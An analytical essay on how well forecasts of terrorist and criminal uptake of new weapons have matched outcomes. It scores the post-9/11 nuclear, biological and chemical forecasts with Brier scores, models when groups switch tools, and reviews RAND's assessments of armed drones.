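# Why forecasts of technology misuse overshoot or undershoot real uptake

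## What a misuse forecast claims and how it can be scored

A misuse forecast is a prediction that terrorists, criminals or hostile states will take up a particular weapon or tool. Governments use such forecasts to decide what to guard and what to restrict, but the outcomes have varied widely. As Brian Michael Jenkins recounts in RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017), many analysts presumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that terrorists would go on to kill tens of thousands of people with biological or nuclear weapons, which did not happen. By contrast, many armed groups have adopted drones. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which logs political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years.

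Most forecasts are harder to compare with outcomes than these. "Terrorists will use drones" could mean that one group will fly one and crash it, or that hundreds of groups will use them every week. There are several stages between a tool working and it doing great damage, and forecasts often don't distinguish between them.

### The stages of uptake

| Stage | What has happened | What an analyst might see |
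|---|---|---|
| Capability | Someone has shown that the tool can do the job | A laboratory test or public demonstration |
| Interest | An actor wants the tool | Forum posts, propaganda, seized notes |
| Acquisition | An actor has it | Purchases, seizures, arrests |
| Trial | An actor tries it in an attack | Failed or foiled attacks |
| Success | It works at least once | An attack that achieved its aim |
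| Routine use | Many actors treat it as an ordinary method | Repeated attacks in several places |
| Large harm | Deaths or losses reach a level that the forecast names | Casualty and loss figures |

Uptake means actual use, including trial use. Interest, possession and demonstrations don't count, though many warnings are based only on these. A single attack can cause large harm before use becomes routine.

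An outcome can be unlikely even when every step towards it is likely. Suppose a tool works, and five steps remain before one devastating attack (someone wants the tool, gets it, tries it, succeeds, and does large harm). If each step has an 80 percent chance given the step before, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success, because a test of what an AI model can do is an imperfect proxy for the harm that follows.

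An overshoot is a forecast of more or earlier uptake than occurred. An undershoot is a forecast of less or later uptake, or a rise in uptake that nobody forecast. Jenkins gives an example of each. Analysts once worried about surface-to-air missiles, which terrorists have rarely used, and failed to anticipate the internet, which changed how terrorists recruit and communicate.

Calling a forecast an overshoot or an undershoot means little unless a stage of use and a date are specified. In 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter fitted to spray nerve gas, but it crashed. The Islamic State's first known success with an armed drone came in October 2016. *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020) gives both dates and describes a typical pattern in which early attempts underperform, the commercial product improves,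 the success rate jumps, and defenders then develop countermeasures. It argues that dismissing the early attempts as failures is a mistake, because they are part of how a group learns. Even so, a 1994 forecast of routine use by 2000 would have been an overshoot, although it named the right technology.

### When an actor switches

The jump would take a long time because most violent groups already have weapons that work. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019) note that historians of terrorism find an almost exclusive reliance on the gun and the bomb. The choice between the two depends on a group's goals and size. A group with few recruits tends to avoid firearms because a gunman runs a high risk of death or capture. Basit (2025) writes that terrorists mostly stay with proven tactics because experiments with new technology must offer enough expected utility to be worthwhile.

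A simple sum captures this. For any method, take

success chance × value of success − running cost − learning cost.

The switching condition holds when the sum is larger for the new tool than for the existing alternative, which is the method the actor would otherwise use for the same purpose. The actor usually already knows how to use the existing alternative, so it requires no further learning.

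Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that the old method succeeds 60 percent of the time, a success is worth 10, and running it costs 2. Its expected net value is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. The new tool yields 15 per success and costs only 1 to run, but it works just 30 percent of the time and costs 3 to learn, so its expected net value is 0.3 × 15 − 1 − 3 = 0.5. A sensible user would keep the old method. If the new tool's success rate doubles and its learning cost falls to 0.5, its value rises to 0.6 × 15 − 1 − 0.5 = 7.5, and a sensible user would switch.

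Suppose this improvement takes ten years at a steady pace, so the new tool's sum rises by 0.7 a year. Suppose also that there are 1,000 groups, and that the worth of their existing alternatives is normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Each group switches once the new tool is worth more than its own alternative.

| Year | New tool's sum | Groups that have switched, of 1,000 |
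|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 23 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 159 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 500 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 841 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 977 |

The share of groups using a much-discussed tool rises from about 2 percent in year 3 to 84 percent in year 6, with no dramatic change in the tool itself. An analyst who looked in year 3 might reasonably conclude that the early warnings were overblown.

This is a standard result in the economics of innovation. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, show that adoption follows an S-shaped curve when users value a product differently and its cost is steady or falling. Identical users who hear about the product from one another produce the same curve, so one cannot infer the cause from the shape. Hall and Khan add that the choice at any moment is between adopting now and adopting later. When the benefits are uncertain and the cost of learning to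 use the tool cannot be recovered, waiting has value, and a cautious actor will hold off until the new tool is clearly better. In the example, a typical group that wanted a margin of 1.4 would wait until year 7.

The calculation above assigns the whole learning cost to one attack. A gang that expected to use the tool ten times could spread that cost, which would start at 0.3 per attack instead of 3, and would switch before the end of the second year. Fraudsters, who repeat the same crime all day, should therefore switch sooner than a group planning a single attack.

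The change is also hard to reverse. By year 5 the tool succeeds 45 percent of the time, and a group that has learned it gets an average of 0.45 × 15 − 1 = 5.75 from it, compared with 4 from the old method. Defenders would have to push the success chance below a third to make that group return to the old method.

Some tools are worth almost nothing to an attacker without a complement, a second technology or service such as a way to collect payment. When the complement arrives, a tool's value can jump within a year. Low cost can also make up for unreliability. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives the example of phishing kits, ready-made packages for stealing passwords, which were unreliable at first but still profitable at scale. The paper argues on these grounds that low uptake of AI agents by attackers is unlikely to last. This is a reason to keep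 tracking the factors that determine a tool's value, but it doesn't show when uptake will rise.

Some people adopt a technology before its benefits are clear. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, accepts that most violent groups adopt a technology late, after it has become cheap, available, proven and easy to use. But it also cites Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader who set up a computer bulletin board for white supremacists in 1984, when fewer than one American in ten owned a computer and his own peers were sceptical. A forecast based on the typical group will miss such early adopters, which matters most where a single success could do great harm.

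### Scoring a probability

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which Brier (1950) devised for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The modern form, described in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does.

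The score is useful because forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30 percent and says so can expect an average score of 0.21, where lower is better. Rounding down to zero raises the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50 percent raises it to 0.25.

Brier also gave a standard of comparison, the score of a forecaster with no skill. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on his original scale, which ran from 0 to 2. Someone with no skill who said "30 percent" every day would have scored 0.42. Weather forecasters can look up that base rate, which is how often such events happened in the past. For a new weapon the base rate is often zero or unknown, so it is much harder to say what an unskilled forecaster would have predicted.

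A single non-event does not prove a probability forecast wrong. In a 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar, security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29.2 percent on average. After the decade passed without one, *Just You Wait!* (Shermer, 2016) treated this as a failed prediction. Arms Control Wonk (2009) had earlier supposed that 2010 would need to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid. Both treated the estimates as predictions that an attack would happen, although the ten-year estimate also implied a chance of about 71 percent that none would.

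The quiet decade is weak evidence against the experts. If a reader starts out equally confident in an analyst who said 30 percent and one who said 1 percent, the reader's confidence in the second should rise from 50 percent to about 59 percent, because the non-event was somewhat more likely on the second view (0.99 against 0.70). Ten independent forecasts of 30 percent with no events would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is under 3 percent if the forecasts were sound. But forecasts about related weapons, made by the same people in the same year, are not independent and tend to be right or wrong together.

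A forecast is easier to score if it gives a yearly probability. According to Graham Allison of Harvard's Belfer Center, Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in 2007 that the probability of a nuclear explosion, with American and European cities included, was 20 percent per year. If he meant that rate to last, the chance of no explosion was 11 percent over ten years and 1.4 percent over nineteen.

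The Brier score is nearly useless for very rare events over any period that people care about. Forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent imply a tenfold difference in risk, but if the event does not happen, their scores differ by only about 0.0001.

### Warnings that resist scoring

Many warnings contain no number. The National Interest's *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* reports the views of more than 200 senior executives and officials in late 2003. Almost three-quarters thought a major terrorist strike on the United States was likely before the end of 2004, and a similar share expected one that would exceed 9/11 and "might well involve weapons of mass destruction". The date allowed a check, and no such strike came, but no outcome could contradict "might well". Jenkins mentions another phrase, "not if, but when", which is even harder to disprove because it gives no date.

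A forecast can give a numerical probability and still be too vague to score. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, asked about a biological attack with "numerous fatalities", and two careful people could disagree about whether ten deaths would count. Forecasts also change as others repeat them. Lugar's nuclear question concerned an attack "somewhere in the world". Johns Hopkins APL (2024), the university's applied physics laboratory, lists later works that cite the survey, and one of them misreports this as an attack on the United States, as does Shermer. Other statements are mistaken for forecasts. Jenkins suggested in the early 1980s that terrorists might fly hijacked airliners into large buildings, but he insists that he meant it only as a possibility. It therefore doesn't count as a correct prediction, and it would not have been an overshoot if the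 attack had never happened.

Conditional forecasts are harder still to score. Allison judged that "if all the governments stay on autopilot" a nuclear 9/11 was more likely than not by 2014. No attack came. A defender can say that governments did more than before, so the condition failed and the forecast was never tested, while a critic can say that there would have been no attack anyway. The outcome cannot settle this, because we can't observe what would have happened if governments had acted differently. Allison's condition was also unusually strict, since it required governments to do no more and no less than they were doing at the time, and hardly any government does that for ten years. A warning may also prompt the action that makes it come out false.

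A forecaster can partly solve the problem by giving a probability for each branch. For example, the forecast might be 51 percent if governments do nothing new and 10 percent if they act, with a 60 percent chance that they act (these figures are again invented). The overall forecast is then 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.6 × 0.10, or about 26 percent, which anyone can score. Evidence from the earlier stages of uptake also helps. If better security prevented the attacks, there should be some trace of people who tried to get the weapon and failed. A long absence of such traces favours the critic, provided that investigators could have found them.

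Fraud communities can differ widely in how much they discuss generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, and found 1,102 mentions of it. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community, 3 in the one about attacking banks and 5 in the one about laundering money. The first mention came 18 months after the release of ChatGPT in the bank community and 27 months after it in the laundering community. Community size explains only part of the gap, since AI came up in about 1 percent of the hacking posts and comments and in 0.05 percent of those about banks.

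One reading is that criminals talk about AI but seldom use it to commit crimes. But Sundriyal and colleagues also presume that posts about banks and forged identities are followed up in private messages or escrow channels, which researchers did not observe. Looking at the tools criminals use may not show which reading is right. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground, finds that criminals there have mostly adopted mainstream products rather than purpose-built criminal ones, and a scam email written with an ordinary chatbot can look much like any other. An observed count of AI-assisted crimes is therefore a minimum, and a forecast that exceeds it may have been right.

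## Terrorism with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons

Forecasts of terrorism with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons should be easier to check than most forecasts of misuse, because a nuclear explosion can't pass unnoticed the way a scam email written with AI can. (A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Several well-known forecasts from the years after 9/11 gave both a probability and a date, and their deadlines have all passed. The nuclear and radiological forecasts are simple to settle, but the chemical ones are harder because armed groups did use chemical weapons, though they killed far fewer people with them than the forecasters feared.

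### The 2005 survey

The most complete set of forecasts comes from Senator Lugar's survey, which he sent to 132 specialists in arms control and national security in late 2004 and early 2005. The 85 who replied gave probabilities for four events, each over five and ten years. The nuclear question covered any attack with a nuclear explosion, whoever carried it out. The biological and chemical questions each covered only a major terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities", and the radiological question covered only a terrorist dirty bomb "that affects a major portion of a city".

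| Type of attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Most of the means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question put the risk at 100 percent, and one put it at zero. On the ten-year chemical question, three said zero and three said 100 percent. A headline figure such as 29.2 percent shows almost none of this disagreement.

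Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of an attack of any of the four types was "as much as 70%" over ten years and as high as 50 percent over five. He had not asked the experts for a combined estimate and didn't explain how he arrived at his. He warned against simply compounding the four risks, because they were not independent. Compounding the medians anyway gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6, or 67 percent, over ten years and 48 percent over five, close to his figures. If the risks tend to rise and fall together, the true combined risk is lower, so he may have meant 70 percent as a ceiling.

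### Two forecasts of "more likely than not"

Allison's 2004 book, *Nuclear Terrorism*, called a nuclear terrorist attack "more likely than not". Mueller (2012), in *Terror predictions*, a sceptic's collection of such warnings, quotes the book as referring to an attack "on America". Allison (2018), in an article also titled *Nuclear Terrorism*, recalls the forecast as covering an attack anywhere in the world. The difference does not affect how the forecast is scored, because neither happened.

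Allison also bet his colleagues $51 to their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before 31 December 2014. By his account, the bet, unlike the forecast, did not depend on what governments did. He lost, and writes that he was happy to lose.

Four years after the book, a commission that Congress had set up to study weapons of mass destruction made a similar forecast. Former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led it, and Allison was one of its nine members, so its forecast was not independent of his. The executive summary of the WMD Commission's *World at Risk* (2008) opens with the forecast that, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear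 one.

The forecast left unclear what would count as such an attack. Congress had asked the commission to study all four types of weapon, but the commissioners covered only biological and nuclear weapons, which could kill the most people. The forecast also set no minimum number of deaths. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, Henry Sokolski, a commissioner who disagreed with the emphasis on terrorism, said that the prediction depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a single letter that killed one or several people. Graham, defending the report, pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. Many readers probably took the sentence as a forecast of mass death, which it did not specify.

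### What happened by the deadlines

No nuclear attack took place by any of these dates, and none has since. No dirty bomb has contaminated a large part of a city. *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (Mauroni, 2014) checked the commission's forecast a few days after it expired. Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, found no terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction anywhere in the world, only anthrax hoaxes and a few abortive attempts to use ricin, a plant toxin. He did not use the FBI's much wider definition of such weapons, which includes ordinary explosives.

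*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) is a long critique of Lugar's survey, published by the same Johns Hopkins laboratory that catalogued citations of it. It assumes that none of the survey's four types of attack had occurred by 2024. That is too hasty for chemical weapons. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off a series of chlorine truck bombs. Some killed a dozen people or more, mostly through the blast, while the gas sickened hundreds. Whether these were chemical attacks with "numerous fatalities" depends on whether the chemical itself must cause the deaths.

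The deadliest chemical attack of the period came on 21 August 2013, when sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States and many other governments blamed Syrian government forces, but the Syrian government denied responsibility. The attack fell within the survey's ten years and caused numerous deaths, but it does not count if a government carried it out, because the chemical question specifies a "terrorist attack". Lugar never defined the term, but another of his questions asked whether terrorists or a government would be more likely to carry out a nuclear attack, so his respondents had good reason to treat the two as separate. The nuclear question has no such restriction, so a government's nuclear attack would have counted.

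The 70 percent figure is harder to judge because Lugar described it as the risk of "a WMD attack". The attack in Ghouta fits the literal wording, but he derived the figure from answers to the narrower questions, so the experts can't be credited with predicting that attack.

The Islamic State is the main exception to the rarity of such attacks. It used chlorine in Iraq and Syria from about 2014 and sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, from 2015, and analysts have counted dozens of its chemical attacks. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held it responsible for mustard attacks on the Syrian towns of Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016. These attacks don't fit the survey's wording, because the survey's ten-year period ended by mid-2015 at the latest and the group killed few people with chemicals compared with guns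 and bombs.

The chemical attacks count as uptake. A 2005 forecast that a terrorist group would use chemical weapons repeatedly within about a decade, with no death toll given, would have been right. The commission left chemical weapons out of its report because other weapons could kill more people, but chemical weapons were the ones a terrorist group later used.

### What the scores can show

The table below gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for the forecasts that clearly did not come true. It treats "more likely than not" as 51 percent, the figure Allison used for his bet. The last row is a new forecast he made in 2018.

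| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack (survey mean) | 29.2% | Mid-2015 | 0.085 |
| Major biological terrorist attack (survey mean) | 32.6% | Mid-2015 | 0.106 |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city (survey mean) | 39.8% | Mid-2015 | 0.158 |
| Terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction (WMD Commission) | 51% | End of 2013 | 0.260 |
| Nuclear terrorism (Allison's bet) | 51% | End of 2014 | 0.260 |
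| Nuclear terrorism (Allison, 2018) | 51% or more | End of 2024 | 0.260 or more |

The chemical question is missing because its outcome is open to dispute. The experts' mean forecast of 30.5 percent would score 0.093 if no event counted and 0.483 if the Iraqi chlorine bombs did.

Someone who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The survey's means did better than that, and the others did slightly worse. Someone who said 1 percent every time would have scored 0.0001, but that score wouldn't show good reasoning, because the lowest forecast always scores best when nothing happens.

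The scores also don't show that the experts of 2005 were badly wrong as a group. If their mean estimates were right and the three events in the table were independent, the chance that none would happen in ten years was 0.708 × 0.674 × 0.602, or about 29 percent. If the risks were linked, the chance was probably higher. The twenty-year record is stronger evidence. None of the events had happened by 2025, and the chance of that would have been about 8 percent if the same risks had continued for a second decade. But the experts made no forecast for that decade, so this is evidence against anyone who thought the risks would last, and only indirectly against the experts.

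Some individuals did much worse than the group. The four who put the ten-year nuclear risk at 100 percent each scored 1, the worst possible score. Their forecasts were proved wrong because they had allowed no chance that the event would not happen.

Allison defends his record by comparing the first quiet decade to a single toss of a slightly weighted coin. He writes that proving him wrong statistically would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack. He is right about proof, since even four quiet decades would have about a 6 percent chance if his estimate were correct, but a reader can reasonably change their mind sooner. Someone who started out equally confident in Allison's estimate and a rival estimate of 5 percent per decade should be about 79 percent confident in the rival after the two quiet decades that ended in 2024.

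### How the survey was done

Booker and colleagues also object to how Lugar collected his numbers. He and his staff chose people they knew and thought influential, so the answers cannot represent the views of specialists in general. Almost all respondents answered almost every question, although none was likely to be an expert on everything from nuclear smuggling to disease, so Booker and colleagues conclude that many of the answers were not expert answers. Lugar did not ask for reasons or ranges, and he did not publish the individual replies, so nobody can now find out why the experts disagreed so much.

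The answers also bunched around the middle. Over the eight probability questions, 12.3 percent of answers fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with 4.5 percent in the band below and 3.7 percent in the band above. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know, which would push up the means, but only modestly. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of the 79 answers fell between 50 and 59 percent. If all 13 were exactly 50 percent, dropping them would lower the mean from 29.2 to about 25 percent.

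Booker and colleagues are less convincing when they call the experts' predictions poor. Taking the five-year means as rates of attack, they calculate that the chance of no attack in fifteen years was between 44 and 61 percent, depending on the type of weapon, and compare this to flipping a coin. But a forecast that gave the actual outcome a roughly even chance has not done badly enough to be rejected. They also update the survey's answers to account for the years without an attack, though only as an illustration, and the ten-year nuclear mean falls only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent.

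Their strongest evidence is how others used the survey. Lugar had written plainly that it was not a scientific poll. Of 119 later documents that cite it, they class 105 as uncritical. Only 14 of the 94 that quote its figures mention how widely the answers varied. Dan Diller, who worked on the survey with Lugar, told them that the published report put the percentages first because these would get the most press attention.

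### A sceptic's list

Collections of failed warnings can mislead in the other direction. Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that governments exaggerate terrorism, gathered dozens of quotations from 1974 to 2011. In 2003 John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said there was a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a nuclear or other weapon of mass destruction within two years. In 2004 William Perry, a former defence secretary, gave even odds of a nuclear terror strike by the end of the decade. The list does show that senior people often gave such warnings.

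Mueller's list of predictions can't show how often forecasters were wrong. He doesn't say how he chose the entries, and someone looking for alarming predictions will pass over the dull ones that proved accurate. The list also includes threats from Osama bin Laden, who was not a neutral forecaster, and a few remarks that play down the danger.

At least two forecasts that predicted the use of these weapons, but not mass death, held up quite well. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, said in 2000 that President Clinton had put the chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years at 100 percent. The anthrax letters arrived the following year. In 1996 the historian Walter Laqueur wrote that most terrorist groups were unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future but that some "almost certainly will".

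### Why most groups kept to guns and bombs

The forecasters were right that some terrorists wanted these weapons. Bruce Hoffman recounts in *Low-Tech Terrorism* (The National Interest) that al-Qaeda tried and failed to buy uranium in 1993 or 1994. In August 2001 its leaders spent three days with two Pakistani nuclear scientists. It also had an anthrax project in Afghanistan, which specialists judged to be at least two or three years from producing enough for a weapon. Despite these efforts, al-Qaeda never got as far as testing a nuclear or biological weapon.

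Hoffman says terrorists generally prefer guns and bombs because they are easy to use, cheap and more certain to work. He quotes Brian Jenkins, who wrote in 1985 that terrorists "appear to be more imitative than innovative". The London bombings of 2005 killed 52 people and cost less than £8,000, including a training trip to Pakistan. When the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group, used chlorine against an army base in 1990, they killed nobody and the wind blew the gas back towards their own lines. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University collected about 200 cases in which terrorists, criminals or others used biological agents, and found that they had killed no more than ten people in total. Very few groups would reach the switching condition when bombs are already so cheap and reliable.

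The Aum Shinrikyo cult had a great deal of money, its own laboratories, trained scientists and several years to work, advantages that most groups lack. Yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, a quarter of the number killed in the 2005 London bombings, and Mauroni notes that the cult failed to develop any biological agent. People can know from books how a weapon works and still be unable to make one reliably, because much of the skill comes from practice alongside others who already have it. A secretive group has trouble recruiting such people or letting its members learn from outsiders, and mistakes can injure members or attract the police.

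Large plots also need people who can plan and manage them. Allison calls organisational capability the terrorists' "Achilles' heel". He credits the planning of 9/11 largely to one man, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, and al-Qaeda's later advances in bomb-making to another. A group that depends on one or two such people can suddenly lose that capability if it loses them.

The anthrax letters are an exception. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent them, but he died before he could stand trial, and some scientists doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had years of hands-on experience and needed no organisation. The Islamic State had a different advantage. It controlled whole cities, with their laboratories and trained staff, so it could work more openly than a hidden cell.

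None of this explains why Aum took on such a difficult project. Dolnik (2006), in *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, compared four organisations, including Aum, on ten factors that might drive innovation. He found that terrorists mostly make small improvements to their existing methods. The best sign that a group would try something radically new was a fascination with a particular weapon or with innovation itself. Groups without this fascination respond to pressure by adjusting their methods, choosing a wider range of targets or attacking harder.

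A group fascinated by a weapon values it for its own sake as well as for what an attack achieves, so it may switch to it when a practical group would see no reason to. Four cases can't establish how common such groups are, but they suggest that analysts should look for such fascination as well as ask what most groups would do.

### Warnings that usually fail

Allison also replies to his critics that accuracy is not the main point. He admits that he may have slipped "from analysis to advocacy", and says it matters little whether the odds are 51 percent or 15 percent, because an attack would be devastating and the precautions are cheap. He borrows a calculation from the investor Warren Buffett, in which a risk of 10 percent a year makes a nuclear terrorist attack within fifty years 99.5 percent likely. If governments cut the risk to 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding an attack over the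 same period is 60.5 percent.

The basic argument for preparing against unlikely attacks is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 percent chance of happening. A programme that halved that chance would save 500 lives on average. It would be worth a lot of money, even though 99 out of 100 warnings of such attacks would not be followed by one.

A small probability of a catastrophic attack can justify action without being overstated. Governments have to divide their money among threats such as nuclear smuggling, disease and ordinary bombs, so they need to know whether a risk is closer to 51 percent or 1 percent. Hoffman describes a doctrine, attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, of treating a 1 percent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty, which disregards that difference. Alarming forecasts may also lose their effect.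 Mauroni complained in 2014 that talk of an attack "within the next five years" no longer brought in money or attention.

Prevention may also have worked, most plausibly against nuclear weapons, because no group can build a bomb without weapons-usable material. When the Soviet Union broke up, 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons lay scattered across 14 of the new states. Cheney, then defence secretary, said in 1991 that even a 99 percent success rate in controlling the Soviet arsenal could leave as many as 250 weapons loose. According to Allison, American funding and Russian cooperation got all of the tactical weapons back to Russia. Most of this happened well before 2004, so forecasters in 2004 could already take it into account. Later measures are more relevant to their forecasts. Allison lists the removal of all weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, the closure or conversion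 of more than 50 research reactors, and the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders.

The case is weaker for biological weapons. In January 2010, about a quarter of the way to its deadline, the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010) gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, and two Bs and a C for its work on nuclear dangers. It also said that the overall risk had continued to grow. By the commission's own account, then, the decisive action in its "unless" clause had not yet come, at least against the threat it thought most likely. The grades don't quite prove that the condition went unmet, because they covered only one government and the first fourteen months, and the F was for responding to an attack, not preventing one. But they make it hard to credit biodefence policy with the quiet years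 that followed. Mauroni doubted that sound policy was the reason. He thought the fight against al-Qaeda might have stopped such plans, or that the groups had never been very interested or capable.

Al-Qaeda's anthrax project is the clearest case in which outside force may have prevented an attack. The group had recruited an American-trained microbiologist and was making some progress when the United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001. Al-Qaeda's affiliates kept trying, and intelligence reports from 2010 described its Yemen branch working on ricin, but no mass-casualty attack followed. That could be because counterterrorism forces kept disrupting the work, or because it was too hard for the people who attempted it.

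## Armed drones

After 9/11, some officials feared that terrorists would use unmanned aircraft to cause mass casualties. In *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons*, a 2005 review, Gormley recounts that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, reportedly sent the White House a classified memo in the summer of 2002 warning of the spread of cruise missiles and drones, including crude ones that terrorists might use against the United States. Two months later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cruise Control*, Rumsfeld publicly warned that an enemy could hide a ballistic missile on an ordinary cargo ship off the American coast. Early in 2003, officials told reporters that Iraq might be building small drones to release chemical or biological agents inside the United States. Investigators later found that Iraq had not equipped its small drone to release such agents.

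As reported, these warnings gave no probability or date. Gormley's own assessment was more careful. He worried most that a terrorist group would convert a small kit-built aeroplane to fly itself, which he estimated would take at least two years of determined effort and some outside help. A New Zealand engineer had said in 2003 that he could build a cruise missile in his garage for under $5,000. Gormley replied that turning shop-bought parts into a reliable aircraft takes skills that come from experience. He called a terrorist drone a "low-probability, but high-consequence threat, at present" and added that technology was changing fast enough to alter this. He gave little attention to model aircraft, which could carry a few pounds at most.

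Terrorists and other armed groups made few known attempts to use drones before 2014. Apart from Aum Shinrikyo's crashed helicopter, the most serious efforts came from groups with state backing. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, flew Iranian-supplied drones over Israel twice by April 2005 and sent at least three more during the 2006 war, all of which Israel shot down. In the United States, police arrested Rezwan Ferdaus in 2011 over a plan to fly model aircraft packed with explosives at the Pentagon and the Capitol. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues doubt that the plan would have worked even if nobody had caught him. A 2002 forecast that terrorists would be attacking American targets with drones by 2014 would have overshot.

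### RAND's comparison of the attacker's options

RAND's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008), written for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, was the most thorough study of the question and came in the middle of this quiet period. It used a "red analysis of alternatives", which compares ways of attacking by their benefits, costs and risks as the attacker would see them ("red" is military shorthand for the enemy). The study made this comparison because an attacker always has other options, so it isn't enough to show that a drone could do damage.

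RAND's analysts started with what an attack is supposed to achieve. According to *Terror from Above* (Card, 2018), a critique by a US Air Force reserve officer, they considered three outcomes: injuring or killing people, damaging property, and disrupting an activity. To judge whether a weapon could achieve these, they looked at its payload, type of munition, accuracy, and likelihood of reaching the target. They compared drones and cruise missiles with vest bombs, car bombs, mortars and other options. A weapon with a large payload needs less accuracy, which favours a car bomb over a small aircraft if the attacker can park close enough.

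The next step was to ask which of an attacker's problems an unmanned aircraft would solve best. RAND examined five:

- getting past the defences around a site
- attacking from outside the country's borders
- carrying out several attacks at the same time
- keeping up a campaign of attacks
- spreading an unconventional weapon over a wide area from the air

The analysts then looked at other ways to solve each problem. An attacker facing a fence, for instance, could fly a drone over it or choose a target without one. According to 2008 coverage of the study in the trade publication SpaceNews, RAND pointed out that the United States had fairly porous borders and many poorly defended targets, which attackers could hit with much cheaper weapons.

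RAND also considered whether the groups could get the technology, what it would cost, whether they were able and willing to learn to operate it, and whether they were drawn to new technology. Card quotes its conclusion that wide use was unlikely because of the "greater complexity, technological uncertainty, cost, and risks" of these weapons, which RAND called a "niche threat".

Calling a threat "niche" is mainly advice about planning. *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009), a RAND follow-up, explains that existing security work can cover a niche threat. A threat deserves separate treatment if it is unusual enough, exposes an important new weakness, or is too likely or too damaging to count as a lesser version of another threat. RAND advised against ringing the country with sensors and interceptors, which were expensive and could protect only small areas. It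 preferred police work, controls on the technology and recovery plans, most of which would also help against other kinds of attack. It gave no date for its judgement and warned that the likelihood of such an attack was hard to predict. Hezbollah's cruise missile strike on an Israeli ship in 2006 had surprised both Israeli and American intelligence.

Card argued that RAND had overlooked that terrorists also attack to send a message, so a small strike on a famous person or a televised event could be valuable to them even if it caused few casualties. Card also argued that RAND had not allowed for the commercial drone boom. By 2018 a hobbyist could assemble a drone with an autopilot for $2,000 to $10,000. In one experiment, passers-by with three minutes of instruction flew a small drone well enough to identify people through its camera. Card concluded that drones were "indeed a probable threat"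 to the United States.

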